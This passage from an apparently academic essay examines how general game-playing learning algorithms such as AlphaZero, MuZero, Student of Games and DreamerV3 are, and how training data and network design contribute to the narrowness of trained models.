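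Two models can behave identically but have different origins. Suppose one chess program is a network that AlphaZero's algorithm trained through self-play, and another is a table, compiled by hand, that lists the network's move for every possible position. They have the same range by definition because they score the same on every task. Legg and Hutter would treat them alike. In response to Block's conversation machine, they say that if a system succeeds in a wide range of environments, it does not matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Chollet would call neither program intelligent, since each is only the output of a process, but he would find AlphaZero's algorithm worth studying because it also works for shogi and Go.

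The difference between the two programs would matter if someone changed the rules of chess. The network's owner could train it further on the new game and might keep much of its skill, while the table's owner would have to rewrite every affected entry. No test of present behaviour can reveal this difference. Even two networks that give identical outputs can have different parameters and so respond differently to the same fine-tuning, which means that their ranges may differ after a little further training.

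## How general AlphaZero's algorithm is

In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's algorithm "fully generic" and claim superhuman performance "in many challenging domains". They tested it on three games: chess, shogi and Go. These games have much in common, and the algorithm needs most of the properties they share. How well it applies to a new problem depends on which of those properties the problem has and how much people may adapt the problem before training starts.

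### What the algorithm assumes

The training loop works only if a problem meets these conditions:

- **Two opposed players.** The network returns one value for a position, which can serve both players only because one side's gain is the other's loss.
- **Perfect information.** Both players see the whole position.
- **No chance.** A move leads to exactly one new position, so each branch of the search tree has one continuation.
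- **Exact rules.** The program must be able to work out the consequences of moves that nobody has played.
- **A short enough list of moves.** The network assigns a probability to every one.
- **A clear result.** Without a final score *z*, the value estimate has nothing to learn from.
- **Cheap, unlimited play.** Training takes tens of millions of games.

Backgammon fails one of these conditions because it uses dice. Poker fails two because the deal is random and players hide their cards. Negotiating a contract fails nearly all of them because nobody can simulate the other side exactly, the outcome has no agreed score, and the same negotiation can't be repeated millions of times.

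Later algorithms from the same line of research drop some of the conditions.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Stochastic MuZero | Student of Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | two, opposed | one, or two opposed | one, or two opposed | two, opposed |
| Hidden information | no | no special treatment | no special treatment | yes |
| Chance | no | no special treatment | yes | yes |
| Rules inside the search | exact | learned | learned | exact |
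| Score | at the end | at any time | at any time | at the end |
| Needs a great deal of play | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every algorithm in the table still requires at least one of the conditions. Stochastic MuZero can learn how a game works, but it has no method for reasoning about an opponent's hidden cards. Student of Games has such a method but must be given the rules.

MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, does not need exact rules for its search, a second player or a single final score. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the variant Sampled MuZero considers only a sample of the possible actions at each step, so it can handle continuous actions such as the angle of a robot's joint. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) lists two variants that need less play: MuZero Unplugged, which learns by reanalysing recorded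 games, and EfficientZero, which beat average human performance on Atari after only two hours of real-time play.

### Chance and hidden information

MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each move, so when a die roll decides what follows, the search cannot prepare a separate reply for each roll. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which solves this by splitting each turn into two steps. In the puzzle game 2048, for example, a player slides all the tiles in one direction, and then a new tile appears at random. The board after the slide but before the new tile is called an *afterstate*. The player's move fully determines the afterstate, and chance then determines the next state.

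The search tree therefore alternates between points where the player chooses and points where the program draws an outcome at random, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains. This takes five learned functions, compared with MuZero's three. One of the new functions predicts the afterstate, and the other predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. The program also learns its own categories of chance event. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that the program averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, comparable to other learning programs. Antonoglou and colleagues also report that the program matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and played Go as well as MuZero does.

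Hidden information is a harder problem. *AlphaZe∗∗* points out that AlphaZero's planning assumes a fully observable environment, but it also finds that AlphaZero-like methods do surprisingly well at games with hidden information. In rock, paper, scissors, a program that searches for the best single move and always plays it will lose to anyone who notices. The safe strategy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. If both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent.

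*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) replaced AlphaZero's search with one that approximates such an equilibrium. The program represents a situation by what both players can see, plus the probability of each private hand or hidden position. Its network estimates a value for each of these hands or positions. The search alternates between adding positions to the tree and updating the strategy within it using counterfactual regret minimization.

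*Regret* means how much better an action would have done than the strategy the program used. The program adds up the regrets for each action, ignores negative totals and chooses among the remaining actions in proportion to their totals. If the totals in a poker hand are −2 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, the next strategy never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. The average of the strategies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues prove that the whole procedure, including repeated searches during a game, comes closer to perfect play as computation grows and the network's errors shrink.

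"Student of Games" tests its algorithm on chess, Go, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive around London. In Scotland Yard, the algorithm won 55% of games against the best earlier program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search. In poker, it beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by an average of 0.7 chips a hand, with a big blind (the larger forced bet) of 100 chips.

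Student of Games was weaker than AlphaZero in chess and Go, the two of its test games that AlphaZero can play. With 60,000 simulations each, AlphaZero rated 172 Elo points higher in chess, an expected score of about 73%. In Go, the gap was 1,169 points with 16,000 simulations each, and Student of Games won only two of 400 games against an AlphaZero limited to 8,000. Schmid and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when no information is hidden, and attribute the gap to the generality of Student of Games. Poker results also fit a possible trade-off between generality and strength. Supremus, a program built for poker, beat Slumbot by about 25 times as much as Student of Games did, although the two figures come from separate papers.

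Student of Games also needed some adjustment for each kind of game. Its search adds only the most promising move at each expansion in chess and Go, but adds every move in games with hidden information. For poker, Schmid and colleagues cut about 20,000 possible bets to four or five. The method must also list every private situation that fits what the players can see. That is feasible for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but not for Stratego, a board wargame with more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces.

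*Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that takes a different approach to Stratego. It learns to play through self-play, and a separate network learns from those games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program's search samples likely arrangements from this network and tests moves against them. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

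Sokota and colleagues then used the same techniques for a shorter form of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi with two to five players, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The techniques therefore don't require two opposed players either. Sokota and colleagues call all the resulting programs Ataraxos, so the name, like "AlphaZero", refers to both a method and a set of separately trained systems.

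The Stratego system uses one network to arrange the pieces before the game and another to move them, each with its own design and training settings. Its developers separated them because a single network would have had to learn two unrelated tasks. They also say the approach suits problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately, so it still depends on known rules and simulated play that takes little computation.

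### Turning other problems into games

People can also widen an algorithm's use by changing the problem. DeepMind did this in three well-known cases.

AlphaTensor (2022) looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. Any such method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is the product of three vectors, and each costs one multiplication:

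T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

DeepMind's researchers turned this into a single-player game. The player starts with T and subtracts one piece per move, trying to reach zero in as few moves as possible. A game that reaches zero in R moves gives a method with R multiplications.

AlphaDev (2023) wrote short sorting programs in assembly language, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. Each move added an instruction, and the score depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it was.

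The third case is video compression, which *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* singles out as a commercial use of MuZero. Compression software must decide how much detail to keep in each frame without exceeding a limit on the total data. Videos differ so much in difficulty that raw scores are hard to compare. The researchers therefore turned this single-player task into a contest by counting a result as a win if it beat the program's own past results on the same video.

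| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | what remains of the tensor | the program so far, with the contents of registers and memory | statistics about the video and the frames compressed so far |
| Move | three vectors to subtract | the next instruction | the compression setting for the next frame |
| Reward | −1 per move, with a penalty for not finishing | correctness and speed | a win or loss against past results |
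| Network | a new transformer design that proposes a sample of moves | a transformer for the program and a separate encoder for the machine's state | MuZero's learned model with video statistics as input |
| Gain | 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 | sorting five items in 42 instructions instead of 46 | files about 6% smaller at equal quality in tests |

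A standard library for the C++ programming language adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines, and YouTube used the compression system on part of its traffic.

Under the definitions used here, whether human work counts as part of the algorithm's generality depends on what people changed. Writing the rules of the tensor game or choosing a score for video supplies the training environment, so it belongs to the data for the task, and the hours it takes belong to the budget *b*. A new network design changes the learning algorithm, because the algorithm includes the design. AlphaTensor replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network and the way it proposes moves. It also trained on artificial tensors that the researchers had built from random pieces, so they already knew the solutions. AlphaTensor therefore uses a related but different algorithm, and its success doesn't show that matrix multiplication is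 within the original's range.

If every such change counted as part of one general method, the method would include the engineers. By that standard, Deep Blue's method would also be general, since it would include the people at IBM. The three cases are a favourable sample, because researchers chose problems with an exact simulator and a numerical score, and people rarely publish failed attempts to turn a problem into a game. The cases do show that many problems that do not look like games meet the algorithm's conditions after some work.

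### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

A stricter test is to forbid any adjustment between tasks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues ran the DreamerV3 algorithm with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the video game Minecraft. In most of these fields, it did better than methods that specialists had tuned for them.

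DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, as MuZero does, but has no tree search. It trains its policy on imagined sequences that the learned model generates. Much of the work went into making one set of settings suit very different problems. Rewards are an example. If one game pays 1 point for a success and another pays 1,000, an update size that suits the first will be far too large for the second. DreamerV3 compresses such quantities with the function

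symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. A factor of 1,000 becomes a factor of ten, and the network can learn from both.

DreamerV3 still trained a separate network for each task. In Minecraft, it learned without any human examples to find diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps such as making tools. That network cannot play Atari. DreamerV3 is a much stronger case than AlphaZero of a general algorithm that produces narrow models, because it was applied to fifty times as many tasks without being retuned between them. The researchers did prepare the environments. In Minecraft, they made blocks break faster, because a learner that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down for long enough.

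Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), found diamonds after learning only from recorded play. This relaxes the condition of unlimited play but requires recordings of other players.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people hold that a general learning algorithm is mathematically impossible. They usually appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimization in 1997. Let X and Y be finite sets, and let f be an unknown function from X to Y. An algorithm tries m different points in X, one after another, and sees the value of f at each. Call the resulting list of values d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

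Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function f. If all functions count equally, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given list of values. No algorithm finds high values faster on average than another, and none beats random search.

Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples in 1996, and a small case shows why it holds. Suppose each of three inputs has the label 0 or 1, which allows eight functions. After a learner has seen that the first two labels are 0, two functions still fit, one with 0 for the third label and one with 1. Any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other, so no learner can do better on average than a coin toss on the third label.

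The theorem is correct, but it averages over an enormous number of functions that nobody will ever encounter. For example, there are 2⁶⁴ possible 8 × 8 black-and-white images, and so 2 to the power of 2⁶⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. Computer programs of up to a million bits can describe fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of these, a vanishing fraction. Nearly all the others have no description shorter than a full list of the images in each class. Similarly, if chess kept its moves but a coin toss decided the winner of each final position, a network could learn nothing from one such position about the next, and AlphaZero's value estimates would be useless. Real chess is learnable because similar positions tend to have similar results.

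The theorem therefore allows an algorithm to do well on all the problems people care about if it does worse on patternless ones. The theorem also doesn't apply straightforwardly to self-play. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready showed that when the aim is to produce a champion for later contests, some algorithms beat others even on average over all possible problems.

The dispute is about how much structure the relevant problems share. In a 2017 essay against the idea of explosive growth in machine intelligence, Chollet cited the theorem to argue that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the theorem concerns a universe without order. He argued that the actual universe is highly regular, and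 that humans evolved as hunter-gatherers yet built rockets.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues found some evidence for shared structure in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They showed that networks designed for images can also learn patterns in unrelated kinds of data, and that language models prefer simple sequences even before training. These findings support Yudkowsky's view of the theorem. Chollet's weaker claim still holds, because every learner relies on assumptions and will fail where they are false. AlphaZero's assumptions include the seven conditions listed above, and the theorem doesn't help determine how many real problems satisfy them.

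### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had already taken up a related question in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. Since 2008 he had been debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side. His argument has roughly these premises:

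1. If Hanson is right, an AI system's ability in a field comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and from many specialized components, and the overall design of the system matters less.
2. AlphaGo Zero threw away centuries of human knowledge about Go, used a simpler design than earlier versions and played better.
3. If Hanson is right, no single laboratory should get far ahead, because it depends on components from a whole market of companies. DeepMind did get far ahead.
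4. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any system improving itself.

Yudkowsky concluded that simple, general designs can bring large and sudden gains. He granted that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed world where self-play works. But he argued that if even a system without human generality could advance like this, Hanson's expectation of slow, field-by-field progress looked doubtful.

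Hanson accepted the facts but disputed what they show. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple general tool that outperforms people at particular tasks, and computer science already has many of these, such as tools for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In his experience, most software solves its problems with complicated combinations of such tools, where the details matter more than the overall design, so one new tool is little evidence of whether broad competence needs such combinations too. He had made an economic version of the argument after the earlier AlphaGo. He compared a Go program to one product of one firm, which a single invention often transforms, and a system that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy to a whole nation, whose progress comes from many small inventions. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and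 broad, and that the human brain was the only candidate.

Premise 2 is about the learning algorithm, while foom is about what a trained or deployed system can do. AlphaGo Zero showed that an algorithm can become very strong at one game with little built-in knowledge of it. The result gives no evidence that one trained model will cover many fields. Two months later, AlphaZero added support for premise 2 by repeating the result in chess and shogi, but it still trained a new network for each game.

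Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on some premises and Hanson on others. Large language models are broad systems with a fairly uniform design and a simple training objective, which supports Yudkowsky on architecture. They also learn from a vast body of accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and this supports Hanson. Premise 3 has held up less well. Several companies now offer language models of similar strength, and university researchers built Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars after industrial teams had spent millions on Stratego without reaching superhuman play. In games, wider scope has tended to require extra parts, such as Stochastic MuZero's additional functions or the separate set-up network in Ataraxos. This gives Hanson some support, though the number of parts remains small.

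The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, came closer to Yudkowsky's view of architecture. He described systems such as AlphaGo and the language model GPT as a blob of learning ability, a plan for pointing it at a problem, and a lot of training data. He was answering readers who thought that today's "narrow algorithms" could never lead to general intelligence. He thought they were picturing something like a formula for parole decisions, which one cannot even ask to play chess. A trained Go network resembles that formula. The algorithm that produced it can also learn chess, but it cannot learn to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game it can play against itself. Alexander concluded that the learner is neither infinitely narrow nor infinitely general, and that "narrow" and "general" should not be treated as separate kinds.

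His conclusion is sound, but he went too far in saying that AlphaZero can learn any board game. The board games Stratego and Scotland Yard hide information that AlphaZero's search needs.

### Counting human interventions

If generality is a matter of degree, it needs a scale. Alexander's "plan for pointing" suggests measuring how much of the plan people make, which is still most of it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published monograph, proposes counting the settings that people have to choose, called *hyperparameters*, which include the size of each update and the number of layers in a network. It defines a system as adaptive to the extent that it needs no such settings and still performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks.

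This gives four stages. Narrow systems have many settings for their users to choose. Automated systems tune those settings with another algorithm, which has settings of its own. Adaptive systems have no settings, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk accepts that no system without settings exists today, and estimates that a typical applied project involves choosing at least fifty settings and sometimes several hundred.

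Kriuk defines a setting broadly, to include how someone words a request to a language model and which documents they give it. Kriuk therefore concludes that the human has "been moved, not removed". Kriuk adds that far more people work on building and running a leading model in 2026 than worked on a narrow one in 2016. That would support Hanson's side of the argument, but Kriuk gives no figures.

The number of changes that people must make for each new task is a better measure of an algorithm's range than its total number of settings, which includes those that never change. DreamerV3 has a long list of settings, but Hafner and colleagues fixed all of them before running their 150 tasks. Once each environment was ready, it needed almost no changes. AlphaZero needed four or five to go from chess to Go: the two encodings, the noise, the maximum game length and, by one account, the learning rate.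 AlphaTensor needed a new game, a new network and a new source of training examples.

Even this count gives equal weight to interventions that take very different amounts of work. Changing the noise parameter from 0.3 to 0.03 takes a few seconds, while inventing the tensor game took research, yet each could count as one intervention. Hours of skilled work would be a fairer unit, though few papers report them. A method that fails on every task without being adjusted would also score well on this count, which is why Kriuk's definition also requires competitive performance.

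## What training data contribute to narrowness

AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go. It learned only from games of chess, but its input and output also fit only chess, which would keep it from playing Go whatever data it learned from. A model's narrowness can be attributed to its training data only if the same algorithm, with the same input and output formats, produces a broader model when it learns from broader data.

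### Changing one factor at a time

In the notation m = A(D, b), the test compares A(D₁, b) with A(D₂, b), where D₁ comes from one task and D₂ from several. If the second model performs tasks that the first cannot, the data caused the difference. A has to stay the same, including the network design, the interface and the *objective*, the quantity that training optimizes.

Few experiments meet this standard, partly because broader datasets are usually also larger. Suppose one network trains on 100 million chess positions and another on 100 million positions divided equally among four games. The second network sees only 25 million positions from each game. If it sees 100 million from each instead, it gets four times as much training as the first. Keeping the total equal measures what a network can learn from a fixed amount of training, while keeping the amount per game equal measures whether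 one network can learn four games without getting worse at any of them.

### A transformer trained only on chess

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of items called tokens, and each token's representation can draw on all the others. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on chess positions. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves, which would take 8,864 days to analyze one move at a time.

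The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned to predict Stockfish's score for a given position and move. It plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best, without looking ahead. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs play on in lost positions where people resign, that they punish tactical slips more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

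The network's input is a 77-character description of a position plus one move, and its output is a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances, so it could not produce a sentence whatever data it was trained on. It also has weaknesses in chess. Its input includes only the current position, not earlier ones, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When it is winning easily, many moves score near 100%, and it may switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions.

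They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model trained on general text. It was a much weaker chess player, with a rating of 1755 against programs and 66.5% of the puzzles solved, but it could also write and translate. Transformers can therefore be narrow or broad. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, because the two models also differ in size, objective and interface.

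Later chess transformers are stronger but no broader. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, aimed for playing strength instead of imitating Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4's input is a sequence of 64 items, one for each square of a chessboard.

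### Quantity, variety and objective

Ruoss and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that come closer to changing only one factor. Each used a network of about 9 million parameters and data from one million games.

| What changed | Setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of positions | every distinct position equally often | 83.3% |
| | as often as in real games | 49.9% |
| What the network predicts | the value of each move | 83.3% |
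| | the value of the position | 77.5% |
| | Stockfish's best move | 65.7% |
| Network design | transformer | 83.3% |
| | convolutional network | 17.3% |

The sampling experiment separates the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of quantity. Both networks trained for the same number of steps on the same collection of positions, but one trained repeatedly on popular openings. That network solved far fewer puzzles because its training examples were less varied. The comparison of network designs is less informative because Ruoss and colleagues did little to tune the convolutional network.

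Larger datasets also improved puzzle scores for networks of every size. With only 10,000 games, the larger networks began to overfit, which means they fitted their training examples at the expense of new positions. But the extra data was all chess, so it made the networks better at chess, and no amount of it would have taught them Go.

A difference in the amount of training data can look like a difference between training objectives. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks to predict move values, position values or best moves. One position yields about 30 move values but only one position value, so the move-value network had about 30 times as many examples as the position-value network. It rated 235 Elo points higher in a tournament, but the gap disappeared when both networks were given 40 million examples each. The network that predicted best moves stayed about 250 points behind both,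 probably because it saw only good moves and never learned how bad the others were.

The training objective also affected whether a network learned which moves are legal. When Ruoss and colleagues let the networks choose from all 1,968 moves in their notation, the network that predicted best moves chose a legal move at least 99.5% of the time. The network that predicted move values did so at most 10.5% of the time, depending on the test positions, although it was the stronger player. Stockfish had scored only legal moves, so training never corrected the value network's scores for illegal ones. This does no harm in normal play, because a separate program lists the legal moves.

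### One network for several board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer, called MAV, on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Chess960 is chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled at the start. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini language models.

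MAV reads and writes text. Each input begins with commands that name the game and the desired outputs, such as a list of the best moves with their values or the position after a given move. The four games can therefore share an interface, although each has its own board notation. MAV is trained partly to list legal moves, and 99.9% of the moves it recommended in chess puzzles were legal.

| Game | Positions in the training data | Elo points above a basic tree search |
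|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1 billion | 1,317 |
| Chess960 | 1.2 billion | 1,213 |
| Hex | 125.6 million | 713 |
| Connect Four | 21.8 million | 98 |

The ratings are for MAV without search. The basic tree search estimates positions by playing random moves. MAV's lead is smaller in the games with less data, but this does not show that more data would have helped. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the games' complexity explains much of the difference. Connect Four, for example, is a simpler game, so even a basic search plays it fairly well.

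The best evidence for the effect of the data comes from comparing MAV with the chess-only transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. In ordinary chess, the two had nearly equal internal ratings, 1367 and 1370. In Chess960, MAV led by 70 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 60%. Schultz and colleagues think this may be because MAV had trained on Chess960. MAV also has ten times as many parameters, but if size were the main reason, MAV should also lead in ordinary chess.

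MAV cannot hold a conversation because it learned only from games. Its interface would allow one, since MAV uses a language model's design and tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and could receive an English question and print an English answer. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding ordinary text to its training data, possibly with a larger model.

### Interference between Atari games

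One network can get worse at its tasks when it has to learn many of them. Pu, Niu and colleagues studied this in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) with UniZero, a successor to MuZero that merges MuZero's learned functions into one transformer. They also developed ScaleZero, a modified version of UniZero, and tested both on 26 Atari games, using the same human-based scoring scale as for MuZero.

| Algorithm | Networks | Mean score | Median score |
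|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero | 26, one per game | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero | one for all games | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero | one for all games | 39% | 16% |

Joint training lowered both averages for UniZero. Pu and colleagues investigated why in a smaller experiment with eight games. The joint network soon mastered the simple game *Pong*. In the more complex *Seaquest*, its performance improved at first and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and the values in its internal state grew uncontrollably.

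Part of the explanation is *gradient conflict*. Each game produces its own update to the shared parameters, and training applies the sum of these updates. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the update is (4, 0) for *Pong* and (−1, 1) for *Seaquest*. The sum is (3, 1), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction for *Seaquest*. The dot product of the sum and the *Seaquest* update is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. Because this is negative, a small step in the direction of the sum makes the network worse at *Seaquest*.

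Pu and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning but made little difference by the end of training. Limiting the size of the internal state prevented the collapse but also held back the final scores. Reweighting the games' gradients made each training step about 40% slower and gave inconsistent results. The most effective change was a *mixture of experts*, which replaces some layers with several parallel sub-networks and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Training on different games can then change different parameters.

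ScaleZero combines a mixture of experts with a new image encoder, and its mean score was slightly higher than that of the 26 separate UniZero networks. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that the games helped one another, but that doesn't follow, because the comparison changes both the data and the network design. The new design might have raised the scores of separate networks even more. Comparing the two UniZero rows is the fairer test of joint training, and there the jointly trained network scored lower.

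ScaleZero also came close to separate UniZero networks on 18 simulated control tasks, with a mean score of 770 against 787. In this test, each task had its own input encoder, so the tasks shared the core of the network but not the whole interface.

Joint training doesn't always cause interference. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) trained single networks on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello together, and they played about as well as networks trained on one game, or better. All three are simple board games in which players place pieces on a grid, so training on them together probably causes less interference than training on 26 Atari games together.

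### Moving a trained network to another game

Fujita's work also shows why AlphaZero's network cannot handle even a change of board size. Its convolutional layers can cover a board of any size, but they pass their results to fully connected layers, which need a fixed number of inputs. AlphaViT replaces the convolutional network with a transformer that divides the board into patches, and the number of patches can vary. It adds a token for the game being played and another for passing a turn, which Othello allows. AlphaViT is trained the same way as AlphaZero, so this part of the narrowness came from the network design.

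Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) removed the obstacle differently in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used convolutional layers for the move probabilities and condensed the board into a fixed-size summary for the value estimate. They then matched the input planes of one game with those of another, such as the planes for the same player's stones in Gomoku and Hex. Where a plane had a match, they copied the parameters attached to it.

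They trained each network for 20 hours through AlphaZero-like self-play on one game or variant. Then they moved it to another and played 300 games against a network that had trained there from the start. Without any retraining, the results depended strongly on what had changed:

- Networks that moved to a larger board often won more than half their games, and some won all of them.
- Networks that moved to a smaller board usually won less than half, but often still won some.
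- After a change in the board's shape or the winning condition, networks rarely won at all.
- Between different games they also rarely won, although a network trained on Minishogi, a small form of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi.

The networks trained on small boards succeeded on larger ones partly because they had more training. Games on small boards are shorter and faster to compute, so these networks completed more rounds of training in 20 hours than their opponents did. The 97% in shogi may reflect how little of the full game a network can learn in that time.

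The failures after a change in the winning condition are better evidence of how training data contribute to narrowness. Misère Hex uses the same board and stones as Hex, but a player who completes a connection loses. A network trained on Hex can receive every Misère Hex position and make every move, but it has learned to value the wrong positions. Experience of Hex can therefore make it worse at Misère Hex than it would be with no experience of either game.

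Soemers and colleagues then trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new game. Many then won about half their games against networks trained only on that game, and many won more. The transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total, so winning only about half means that the first 20 hours brought no lasting benefit. In a few cases, the earlier training still did harm. Networks transferred from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex often lost most of their games even after retraining. One possible reason is that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, which would distort the network's value estimates.

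*GameSmith* (2026) tests whether varied training prepares a model for game variants it has never seen. It compares language models trained on a large collection of automatically generated games with others trained on just three games. The models played 54 new variants with changed rules, sizes or ways of writing down the position. Against a fixed opponent, the model with more varied training won 39.7% of its games and the other won 26.7%. The difference was largest in grid games, where the win rates were 36.8% and 12.8%. These figures are from before either model began self-play. They support the case for variety, provided the two models learned from similar amounts of data.

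### What a narrow dataset can contain

A dataset about one subject may contain information that is useful elsewhere. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, using the dataset Ruoss and colleagues released. They excluded from training about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They tested the network on positions and chess variants unlike anything in its training data.

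One variant was Chess960. Another was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Both fit the network's interface. In tournaments, the network played five weakened versions of Stockfish, except in Horde, where it played five weakened versions of a program for chess variants.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
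| Place in a tournament of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The network nearly always followed the rules but lost much of its relative strength. A bishop moves the same way in all three games, so games of standard chess contain most of the rules of Horde but very little about how to win it. As Black in Horde, the network won 76 of 250 games, which Mészáros and colleagues see as some adaptation to a new goal. The wins could also come from a habit learned in standard chess, where capturing pawns is usually a good idea.

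The gap between following the rules and choosing good moves was even greater on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. The network's moves were legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of positions, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions. However, against people on Lichess, it did about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, which are of little use in Chess960.

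A dataset's contents also depend on its source. Records of human games contain information about people as well as about chess. Ruoss and colleagues describe Maia, which was trained on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels, including their mistakes. A dataset can also contain more skill than any one of its sources. Mészáros and colleagues cite a transformer that learned from many people's games and played better than any of them, because different players' errors tend to cancel out.

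A collection of chess books is narrow in subject, but it would also teach a model a good deal of English and some history. This complicates proposals to limit a model by removing hazardous data, because the model might still work out a removed topic from the data that remain. Self-play data have fewer such side effects. AlphaZero generated its chess games from the rules and its own earlier play, so they contain nothing about human players or language.

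### Data and encoding in a game network

The easiest way to separate the effects of data and encoding is to ask whether a network's input and output formats can represent other tasks, and whether its training data included those tasks.

| | Trained on one task | Trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Interface fits one task** | AlphaZero's chess network | impossible |
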